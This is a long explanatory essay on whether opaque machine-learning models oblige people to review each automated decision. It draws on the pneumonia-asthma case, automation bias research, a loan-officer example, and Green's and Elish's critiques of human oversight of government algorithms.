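# Should the opacity of complex models oblige people to check automated decisions one by one?

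## The argument and the terms it uses

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed or release on bail. Most of these models get their rules from training on records of past cases rather than from programmers writing them by hand. The resulting model can contain so many interacting numbers that nobody, including its builders, can describe in general how it gets from a person's details to a yes or a no. People disagree about what the users of such a model owe to those it affects. Some hold that users will have to examine each decision before acting on it, and that this is a healthy discipline. Critics reply that people who review a model's outputs tend to approve them, and that thorough testing or a simpler model would protect the public better.

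Marco Tulio Ribeiro, then an AI researcher at the University of Washington, gave the journalist Kathryn Nave an unusually strong version of the first view. Ribeiro is a co-author of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that identifies which features of a single input most influenced the model's output. It doesn't explain what the model would do in other cases. According to Nave, Ribeiro thinks the lack of a general explanation might be a good thing, because it "will force those using such complex models to check decisions individually" instead of leaving the judgment to the model. Nave is paraphrasing him here, so "force" may be her word. Her article is also sponsored content, which the computer company Dell published on its own website.

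Her direct quotations from Ribeiro are more guarded. He told her that explanations are a step in the right direction, "but they do not solve the problem". He said of medical judgments and bail, "I would not be comfortable with a machine learning model making those decisions." He wanted people to make their own decisions with the model's help. He also called LIME's narrow focus a trade-off, because anyone deciding whether to adopt a model would want to understand all the decisions it might make.

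His published work also treats the missing general account as a problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. For the second kind, it proposes showing users a selection of representative predictions, each with its explanation, to help them towards a global understanding of the model. It would therefore be unfair to read Ribeiro's remark to Nave as praise of ignorance, since he was also trying to reduce the limitation in which he saw a benefit.

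### The pneumonia case

Nave reports that Ribeiro's favourite illustration of the danger comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh. Researchers there trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the records, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them more aggressively, usually admitting them straight to intensive care. A model fitted to those records gives asthmatic patients a low risk score. A hospital that followed the score would withhold the care that had made their risk low, and Ribeiro said these patients would have gone home to die.

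Nave attributes the pattern to a neural network, a model made of layers of simple processing units whose connection strengths come from training. She writes that it was 98.5 percent accurate on 4,352 patients, and that the researchers then recommended less accurate rule-based models built on "explicit instructions informed by human expertise". The technical papers differ from her account on each of these points.

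A rule-learning program, not the neural network, revealed the asthma pattern, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had worked on the original project. The program produced a readable rule that a history of asthma means lower risk, and the researchers inferred that the network must have learned the same thing from the same sort of data. The 2015 paper says it "certainly" did, while Caruana's 2017 slides, *Transparent ML*, say "probably". The rules themselves came from patient records rather than from human experts. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that induced if-then rules from the records of 9,847 patients, although clinicians had chosen which attributes it could use. One such rule classed a patient as high risk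 if systolic blood pressure was below 60.

The researchers preferred a third model, logistic regression, for use on patients. It adds up a weight for each attribute to estimate a patient's risk. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma, and the researchers could change it from negative to positive or set it to zero.

Caruana and colleagues do not give the 98.5 percent figure. It probably comes from *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which compared eight models on the 4,352 test patients. Each model picked out the roughly 30 percent of patients it ranked most likely to survive, and for all eight models, fewer than 1.5 percent of that group died. This is an error rate among predicted survivors. It is less impressive than it sounds, because 11 percent of the test patients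 died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 89 percent of the time.

The network outperformed the readable alternatives, but its lead varied between datasets. Caruana and colleagues measure it by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The network scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, while the gap was about 0.02 on the dataset that Nave describes.

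These corrections don't remove the danger of deferring to the model, and if anything they make it clearer why good test results would not have protected patients. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same intensive care, so a low predicted risk for asthmatics counted as correct. Cooper and colleagues openly acknowledged the limits of their data, which covered only patients admitted to hospital. They had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home, and this assumption fails for asthmatics. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds that a later model with the same pattern is correct for an insurer's purposes but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

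The case gives much weaker support to checking decisions one at a time. A readable general statement about all asthmatic patients exposed the error. A doctor considering a single asthmatic patient might well have objected to sending the patient home, but nobody tested this. In an abstract for a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team recalls that a later readable model showed chest pain and heart disease also lowering the apparent risk. The researchers of the 1990s had missed this because their rule learner had produced no rules about either condition.

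The team knew several ways to repair the network's handling of asthmatics, such as retraining it without them. But Caruana and colleagues write that the network stayed out of use because nobody could tell what else might need fixing. They suggest that pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and also looked safe. The researchers therefore used a different model, rather than deferring to the opaque one or arranging for doctors to check its every output.

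### The terms, applied to one loan

Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loans. A self-employed plumber applies for a loan to replace his van, the model's output is a refusal, and a loan officer has to decide whether to send it. The officer is the *reviewer*, the person whose job is to check the output. If she grants the loan, that is an *override*, whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

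The model has *opacity* if the officer cannot follow the route from the application to the refusal, even with every input and output in front of her. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use a similar example. A bank that tells an applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" has given him a reason of sorts but no insight into how the answer came about, like a parent who says "because I said so". They draw on the scholar Jenna Burrell for three sources of opacity: a company may keep its model secret, the user may lack the skill to read code, or the calculation may involve so many variables at once that it does not match any human style of reasoning. In the first two cases, someone may still be able to follow the route, and the bank could pay for that person's help. Ribeiro's remark is about models so complex that even an expert with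 full access cannot give the general account.

That general account is a *global explanation*, which covers how the model behaves across all the applications it may receive. It might show that the model rejects nearly every self-employed applicant with less than three years of accounts, whatever their income. A *local explanation* covers only what drove the output for the plumber, such as two missed card payments last spring. The officer cannot infer from it that missed payments generally lead to rejection. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters in one case may matter little overall, and vice versa.

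The two kinds of explanation also become available at different times. Before the model has processed the plumber's application, Besold and Uckelman note, the bank can get only an account of the mechanism, unless the model is simple enough for people to predict its reasoning in advance. Afterwards, the bank can ask about his particular case. A local explanation can therefore help the officer decide only if she reads it before the bank sends the letter.

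*Case-by-case checking* means that a person examines the grounds of each automated decision before it takes effect. Here the officer would open the file, check whether the plumber missed the payments, consider what else affects the plumber's ability to repay, and be ready to change the result. *Deference* means adopting the output without examining its grounds in that case. An officer who knows that the model has predicted defaults better than her colleagues for ten years may have a good argument for deferring, and whether she does is one of the main points in dispute.

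*Rubber-stamping* is approval as a formality, without an examination that could have changed the result. The officer clicks "confirm" and her name goes on the letter, but she has deferred to the model in a procedure meant to check it. This is hard to detect from outside, because an officer who studied the plumber's file for half an hour and agreed with the model leaves the same signature as one who never opened it. A high rate of agreement does not prove rubber-stamping, since the model may be right most of the time. One also has to know what reviewers do when the model is wrong.

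One reason reviewers might let those through is *automation bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It produces two kinds of error, which experimenters count separately. In an error of *omission*, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the plumber forged his tax return, the model did not flag it, and an officer who would have noticed the forgery on her own approves the loan. In an error of *commission*, the person follows wrong advice. Suppose the model refuses the plumber because his record contains another man's default, and the officer refuses him too, even though the file in front of her shows the mix-up. If a bank has its officers review only refusals, they have no chance to catch the forged return.

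### What "force" could mean

Nave's sentence conflates two claims. The first is a prediction that users who lack a global explanation will check decisions individually. The second is a norm that the lack of a global explanation obliges them to do so. Either can be true without the other. If every loan officer in the country deferred to an opaque model, the prediction would be false, but the officers might still be obliged to check. If officers at a bank checked every decision out of distrust, even though ten years of good results had made checking pointless, their behavior would fit the prediction, but they would have no obligation to check.

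"Will force" is worded as a prediction, but nearly all of Ribeiro's quoted remarks are about what should happen. They concern what explanations should be for and which decisions he would not want a model to make. He told Nave that a model in production never behaves as it did in testing, and that jailing someone by mistake is worse than losing money on an advertisement. Some of his reasons, including these two, would apply even to a model that anyone could understand. A person could therefore accept that a human being should look at every bail decision and still deny that opacity creates the duty.

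As a prediction, the claim also leaves out some of users' choices. They can defer to the model despite its opacity, or refuse to use it, as the Pittsburgh researchers did. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. Opacity leads people to check only if they are determined to use the model and unwilling to trust its outputs.

Evidence about behaviour bears directly on the prediction. Researchers can give some people an opaque model and others a readable one, then compare how often each group examines the grounds for a decision and how many mistakes it catches. The results cannot settle the norm, because people may neglect a duty they really have. They still bear on it indirectly, by showing what a duty to check could achieve. If loan officers with time, training and the full file cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one,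 obliging them to look does nothing for the plumber. It may even harm him, if the officer's signature persuades a court or a regulator that somebody considered his case. A defender of the norm can answer that the fault lies in how banks organise the work, and that the remedy is fewer files per officer and better information in each. The strength of that answer depends on whether reviewers find more errors under better conditions.

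## The case for checking every decision

Ribeiro's remark to Nave is a conclusion with little argument attached. A defender could supply one along these lines:

1. A model's accuracy on test cases does not guarantee its accuracy in use.
2. Without a global explanation, nobody can say in advance where the model will fail.
3. Any given output may therefore be one of the failures.
4. Where an error would do grave harm, someone must examine the grounds before acting on an output that may be a failure.
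5. So where errors would do grave harm, people must check every decision an opaque model produces.

The steps follow from one another well enough, but each needs more than it states.

### What the premises need

Developers usually test a model on cases they have held back from the records that supplied its training data. The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, sets out what such a test can establish. Training adjusts the model to make its expected error as small as possible over some distribution of cases, P:

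R_P(f̂) = E_(x,y)~P [ L(f̂(x), y) ]

A model's low error on test cases drawn at random from one distribution is good evidence that its error will be low on further cases from that distribution, but not on cases from a different one. The premise about test accuracy therefore matters only if the model is used on cases from a different distribution than the test cases, or if the records captured the wrong outcome, as they did for the asthmatics.

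Suppose all the bank's past loans date from years of low interest rates. A model that predicted repayment well in those years may do badly once rates double. The bank can watch for this by comparing predictions with results as loans fall due, but only for people it lent to, so it never learns whether a plumber it refused would have repaid. Still, "does not guarantee" is a weak phrase, since no way of making decisions comes with a guarantee. The argument holds only if there is a real chance of grave error, and somebody has to estimate that chance.

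The case for checking every decision rests on the claim that nobody can say where an opaque model will fail. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) attributes the opacity to the trained network rather than the training procedure, which students in a first course often program themselves. Anyone with access can inspect the network's weights, as Duede points out, but the weights generally have no intelligible meaning in terms of what the network models.

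The bank can still find some weak spots by testing. For example, it can compare the model's error rates for self-employed applicants and employees without knowing what causes the errors. The premise therefore applies only to groups that nobody thought to test. A global explanation of the model would not be enough by itself either, because a rule that asthma lowers risk looks like a mistake only to someone who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics.

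If nobody knows where a model fails, nobody can rule out a failure in the plumber's case, but that doesn't make his case as suspect as every other. Some failures also have nothing to do with opacity. A readable model that is right about 95 borrowers in 100 is wrong about five, and its users may be unable to predict which five, because borrowers fall ill or lose customers. The argument for checking every decision depends on failures in which the model has learned something false and the evidence against it is in the file or within the reviewer's reach, since a reviewer can't catch the others.

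The moral case for checking every decision depends mostly on the claim that someone must look before acting. This claim assumes that a reviewer will often recognise errors without overturning too many correct outputs. It also assumes that no safeguard requiring less work, such as checking a sample or keeping the model away from grave decisions, would protect people as well. In *AI and the expert*, the philosopher Amber Ross (2022) argues instead that when the stakes are high, people should scrutinise more closely whether to use an opaque model at all, because that is when expert help is worth most. They would weigh the benefit of doing the task against the harm of failing at it and the harm of leaving it undone.

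### Confirming an output by other means

A second argument for checking holds regardless of how often models fail. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they give grounds for accepting it. Duede argues that opacity is a problem only in the context of justification. An opaque output cannot weaken the justification for a claim if it merely suggests the claim and the grounds come from elsewhere.

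His clearest case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, a number from the algebraic side of the theory. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They found the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the predictions and built a conjecture around them. The conjecture failed on specially constructed knots, so they revised it, and the revised version is now a theorem whose proof does not use the network.

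In Duede's other, less tidy case, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. This gave scientists reason to look for physical quantities that the theory had left out, and they found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory rests on its fit with physical principles and its own success in prediction.

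A loan officer could treat a model's refusal the same way. She would use the output as a reason to look for trouble in the plumber's file, and refuse him only if what she found would justify a refusal without the model's output. Duede distinguishes high-stakes decisions from his scientific cases. He writes that if a medical decision is based on an opaque output, the inability to explain that output can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified.

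But the plumber's file can't establish whether he will repay in the way a proof establishes a theorem. The officer can verify that he missed two card payments, but to weigh them she has to predict whether he will repay, which is what the bank bought the model to do. If she predicts less well than the model, waiting for her to agree independently will make decisions somewhat less accurate. The argument works best where an expert can easily verify an error, such as another man's default in the plumber's record.

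Ross would look for the independent grounds elsewhere. Patients cannot follow a specialist's reasoning, and they act reasonably in deferring to it because institutions have verified the specialist's competence. She proposes treating some opaque models the same way, which means verifying the source instead of each output. Her conditions are strict:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale.
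- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

Ross accepts that many models already in use may not meet these conditions. She also admits that institutions have no long record of certifying models, and suggests building several with different designs and training data to see whether they reach the same decision. Even then, she would have people make value judgments about particular cases and watch for bias, which is a much narrower job than confirming every output.

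### What the bank owes the applicant

Even if the model predicts repayment better than any officer could, the plumber may object that nobody at the bank can justify the refusal to him. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the person in charge of a high-stakes decision has a duty to be able to justify it by first-order reasons, meaning facts that bear on the case. Someone who defers to the system against the evidence can offer only a second-order reason, that the system has usually been right. Their argument begins with autonomous weapons, which critics oppose partly because a machine cannot appreciate the worth of the person it kills. Putting a human in the procedure meets that objection only if the human exercises moral judgment.

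Automation bias can be divided into two forms. In *weak automation bias*, a person acts on the system's cue, or on the absence of one, without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the conflict by making a proper effort. An officer whose workload makes that effort impossible therefore fits neither definition.

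The weak form is a kind of negligence. An officer who never opens the plumber's file exposes him to a harm she could have prevented. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows the system was trained on too few people with that pattern of work, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well. If the decision proves wrong, they call it biased no matter how little confidence he had in his own judgment, because he had good reason to trust the system less in this case.

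They see two wrongs here. The officer compromises his own autonomy, either by acting against his judgment or by no longer believing he is entitled to judge. He also fails the applicant, who does not get the judgment the officer was there to exercise. They even find such an error more troubling than the same error made by a system openly authorized to decide.

A model's good track record is relevant to the plumber's case. If nine in ten applicants with his score default, that is evidence that he will too. But it gives him little to respond to. If the officer cites two missed card payments, he can show her that he was in hospital that month, which wasn't in the model's data, and she can change the result.

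This argument covers fewer cases than the conclusion it is meant to support. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. Some opaque models may fit that description. The argument also depends little on opacity, which matters here only because it leaves the officer with no reasons to pass on unless she finds some herself. And a hearing could come after the letter, on appeal, unless the harm is irreversible by then, as a week in jail is.

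### Human experts are opaque too

The numbered argument seems to apply equally well to an experienced loan officer. Her record does not guarantee that her next decision will be right. She cannot fully explain how she judges applicants, and any of her refusals may be a mistake. Yet banks do not normally have a colleague repeat all her work. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They think automated systems should justify decisions much as people do, by giving reasons, without exposing their inner workings.

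Psychologists have given this objection some support. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A writer in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, has some sympathy with the complaint about unequal standards but stresses that it concerns algorithms that are *more accurate* than people. The writer says this accuracy needs clear evidence in fields such as hiring and healthcare.

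Peters replies that people who give reasons tend to commit themselves to following them. In follow-up experiments, participants kept choosing the face they had defended, even though they had not originally picked it. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then ignores experience in the next case. An explanation program does not commit the model it explains to anything. It may cite age when the model relies on ethnicity, and the mismatch will persist until a programmer finds it.

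Peters also argues that experts' intuitions often come from training that other people have examined and corrected, so the reasons behind them may be sound even when the expert has forgotten them. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and says he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His evidence concerns consistency more than accuracy. An officer who invents a bad reason for refusing the plumber and then applies it consistently to everyone else becomes more predictable but not fairer.

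In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that models are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles the matter. He argues that human opacity is familiar because human minds developed slowly in similar environments and go wrong in ways other people have learned to expect. Models differ in their data, design and goals, and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. This is plausible, but it applies best to new models. A bank that has used one unchanged model for ten years may know its behavior better than that of an officer who joined last month.

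A model's errors also spread differently from people's. If a model wrongly treats irregular income as a sign of default, it may refuse every plumber with an irregular income at every branch. Fifty officers working separately would probably make more varied mistakes, and a plumber refused by one could try another. Ross relies on a related idea when she treats agreement among many independent experts as an imperfect but reliable sign that they are right. But human errors can be correlated too, since, as Peters concedes, experts may absorb the same prejudices. The argument also supports case-by-case checking less than it first appears to, because an error that recurs in thousands of files is usually easier to see by looking across them than by looking at one, and Ross's own remedy is to build several independent models.

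### What would defeat the case

Every argument so far assumes that reviewers look at the relevant information, and that doing so helps. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which the first assumption failed. In it, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. When the system gave incorrect advice in simple scenarios, students made 33.3 percent more omission errors and 65.8 percent more commission errors than when working without the system. They made the commission errors partly because they consulted less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. More time or firmer supervision might remedy that.

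Errors are harder to remedy when the reviewer has already examined the evidence. In a 2025 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without a system's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the system's. The change improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with an error 38 times. These figures leave out the times when experts rightly kept to their own view, so we cannot conclude from them that review did more harm than good. But the experts had already examined the evidence and reached a judgment, so instructing them to examine it would not have prevented the 38 errors.

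If such failures were usual even under good conditions, the plumber's claim to a hearing would be the only reason left for review. The worries about test accuracy and hidden failures would instead be reasons not to use an opaque model for serious decisions at all.

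## The case that required checking is a false safeguard

A duty to check can do harm if reviewers cannot carry it out. An agency may adopt a model it would otherwise have rejected, reasoning that a person will check the outputs, and then blame that person for missed errors. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. He writes about government but thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment a model produces a particular output, which is roughly case-by-case checking.

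Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green finds these restrictions the easiest to fault, since an agency can avoid them by having someone click "confirm". In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already. Most of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but the injured person has to know about the right and pursue it while the harm continues. Fourteen documents emphasise that officials may depart from the model. Only seven require "meaningful" human involvement, and these come closest to what defenders of case-by-case checking want.

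### Three conditions for meaningful review

None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them:

- The reviewer has the competence and authority to override the model.
- She understands how the model works.
- She does not depend on the model, and weighs all the relevant information herself.

The loan officer already meets the condition about authority, and so do American judges who receive risk scores. Green objects that the power to override a model improves decisions only if people use it in the right cases, and he cites experiments and court records in which they mostly used it in the wrong ones. He also cites an exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a model's errors. His evidence shows that authority is not enough, but not that it is useless. Some regulators warn that a model's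 decisions count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. An officer reviewing a very accurate model might then have to override correct outputs to prove that she was paying attention.

Opacity makes the condition about understanding hard to meet, and policymakers usually propose explanations and disclosure to fix this. Against this proposal, Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use a model's predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. The experiments tested particular explanations on particular people, so better explanations might help.

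Independence from the model may be the hardest condition to meet. According to Green, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they were shown a risk score. A judge who sees a score might therefore give less weight to the defendant's job or family without noticing, even after reading the whole file as required.

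### How a reviewer excuses a faulty model

Officials may want people to be able to override a model because they doubt its accuracy, or because it leaves out something that should affect the decision. Green argues that in both cases they should improve the model and, if they can't, stop using it. In his view, appointing a reviewer lets them keep using it and gives the public a false sense of security.

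Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion, and it ordered that a list of concerns about the tool accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because courts have no reason to use the scores unless they improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some sentences.

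The court's position is more coherent than he allows. When it let scores inform sentences but not determine them, it seems to have meant that a score can make the difference in a close case without settling the sentence by itself. But a wrong score can also make the difference, and the court was counting on judges to notice the error.

*Loomis* is good evidence that officials use discretion to defend these tools, because the court made discretion a condition of using COMPAS. All ten of the survey's documents about contested American risk assessments also stress discretion. But Green has no comparison to show whether, without such assurances, the courts and agencies would have rejected the tools or adopted them anyway with fewer restrictions.

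Green thinks that requiring staff to review a model's output also lets leaders take credit for the model's successes and blame its failures on their staff. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted a model for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the model as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work sloppy and denied that facial recognition had failed, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. With a system that unreliable, almost all the protection depended on the investigators' check. Green accepts that they could have been more thorough,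 but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

### The operator who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

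One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let other cooling water drain away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

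Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. But managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe and had let workers cut corners on valve tests. The designers had also built a control room that gave the operators false information.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly through press coverage and official reports, and leaves legal liability aside. Blaming the operators after the Three Mile Island accident did not prevent reform. The same commission also recommended more attention to how people interact with control systems, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that the accident changed the industry's understanding of such risks. They describe a worse outcome in the US Navy. After the destroyer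 *John McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the ship's confusing navigation system across its destroyers.

Operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the overdoses did not become public for nearly two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly right after highly publicised accidents. A wrongly refused loan gets no such publicity, so her cases are a better guide to crashes and wrongful arrests than to the plumber's loan. A bank could still discipline the officer who signed the refusal letter.

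Later legal work draws similar conclusions about responsibility. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that British and European law should avoid making her a scapegoat. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to people outside it. It points out that contracts limiting liability already distance AI companies from the harm their products cause.

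Green would still hold some reviewers accountable, as would Crootof and colleagues. Green wants a reviewer's accountability to depend on whether the agency should have been using the model at all, and whether anyone could reasonably expect her to catch its errors. Crootof and colleagues write that a person can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A loan officer would meet that test with a full file and an afternoon to read it, but not with two minutes per applicant.

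### Approval before adoption

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must publicly justify a model before using it. He does not want governments to dismiss their reviewers and let models run alone.

The agency first writes a report on whether the model should be used in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the model is. A trustworthy model has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its source code, training data and development are open to inspection. If the model is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mostly on the model. If the model is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people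 decide by default, and the agency may add the model only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If the plan involves reviewers, the agency must also show that they can do what it asks of them. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, because those are quick to run, and then with the officials who would use the model. After adopting the model, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

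The agency then publishes its report, and cannot use the model until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's local precedent is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must respond to them.

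Suppose a state loan fund wanted to use the model that refused the plumber. It would have to publish the model's error rates, perhaps including those for self-employed applicants. It could also plant another person's default in some old files, give its loan officers a mix of altered and unaltered files, and count how many of the planted defaults they caught. If they caught few, the fund could not tell the council that its officers would protect applicants from such mistakes.

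Green does not hold his own proposal to this demanding standard. He offers no evidence that councils or public comments stop bad models, and he calls robust public participation an open challenge. A council can approve a report without scrutiny as easily as an officer can approve a refusal. Opacity is a problem for the council too, since it could have the source code and training data and still miss an error like the asthma pattern. But a public review happens once per model instead of once per applicant, so an agency can devote far more time and expertise to it.

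### Other jobs for a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, share much of Green's pessimism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", after the engineers' shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that a model lacks some human strength and add a person to supply it, without considering how the two will affect each other. Even so, catching errors is only part of one of the nine roles they think a person might have:

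- correcting outputs that are factually wrong, biased or unsuited to the circumstances
- taking over, or stopping the system, in an emergency
- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects
- bearing responsibility for the result
- standing in as a sign that somebody has done something about automation
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human job in existence
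- helping people use the system.

The powers a reviewer needs depend on the role. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to give genuine reasons needs insight into the decision but not necessarily the power to alter it, and one who is there only to take the blame just has to be present.

Green's evidence on missed errors has no bearing on some of these roles. If regulators required a person to approve every trade in a high-frequency market, trading would slow down even if the approvers never found a mistake. The argument from dignity is less secure. Its strong version holds that a decision is more humane simply because a person took part in it, but it is hard to see what the plumber gains from an officer who never opened his file. The weaker version requires the person to do something useful, such as consider the applicant's circumstances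 or let him contest the result. Rubber-stamping defeats that purpose just as it defeats error correction.

Giving reasons brings back Green's worry about legitimacy. If the model is opaque, the officer's explanation of its refusal may be only a rationalisation. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them. They infer that a human being could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not her reasons are accurate. An agency could therefore use her explanations to make a bad model's decisions look legitimate.

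They recommend that lawmakers state what the reviewer is for, or at least require the system's designers to do so, since otherwise nobody can judge whether she is succeeding. This limits Green's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. His argument holds against a law that offers review as protection from a model's errors, as most of the policies he surveyed do. A law meant to give the plumber a hearing would need a different test, and it would fail if officers did not listen or could not act on what they heard, even if they made very few errors.

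### Better review as an answer

Another reply is that reviewers often fail, so agencies should give them better conditions. Crootof and colleagues describe a case that seems to support this. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of accusations that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been easier, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed. Even if it did, no agency should accept a process that gets 44 of every 100 accusations wrong. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but Green would have asked whether it should be using the system at all.

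Green agrees that some improvement is likely, and treats how much is possible as an open empirical question. One promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the model's output. But he gives three reasons to doubt that training and design can fully solve the problem.

He first argues that agencies adopt models because the models predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the models' mistakes. He writes that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is persuasive when the reviewer and the model have the same information, but less so when the officer has information that the model lacks, such as the plumber's stay in hospital.

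He also thinks oversight policies contradict themselves by calling for both consistent rules and flexible discretion. The two do conflict, but a law can specify where each applies. For instance, it could let officers depart from the model when the record is wrong or incomplete, and require written reasons.

His last reason applies even if reviewers catch every error a model makes. Some critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and they might find that surveillance harder to stop once it worked well. This is a serious objection to some uses of models, but it has little force against a loan model unless scoring borrowers is itself unjust.

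American railway regulation shows what a legal duty to improve review can look like. As Crootof and colleagues describe the rules, designers of automatic train-control systems must keep the operator actively involved, warn her in time to act, and tell her what the system is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with what happens in service. Crootof and colleagues concede that such costly regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes do not kill people. But a bank could afford to record how many wrong refusals it expects its officers to catch and compare that with how many they do catch.

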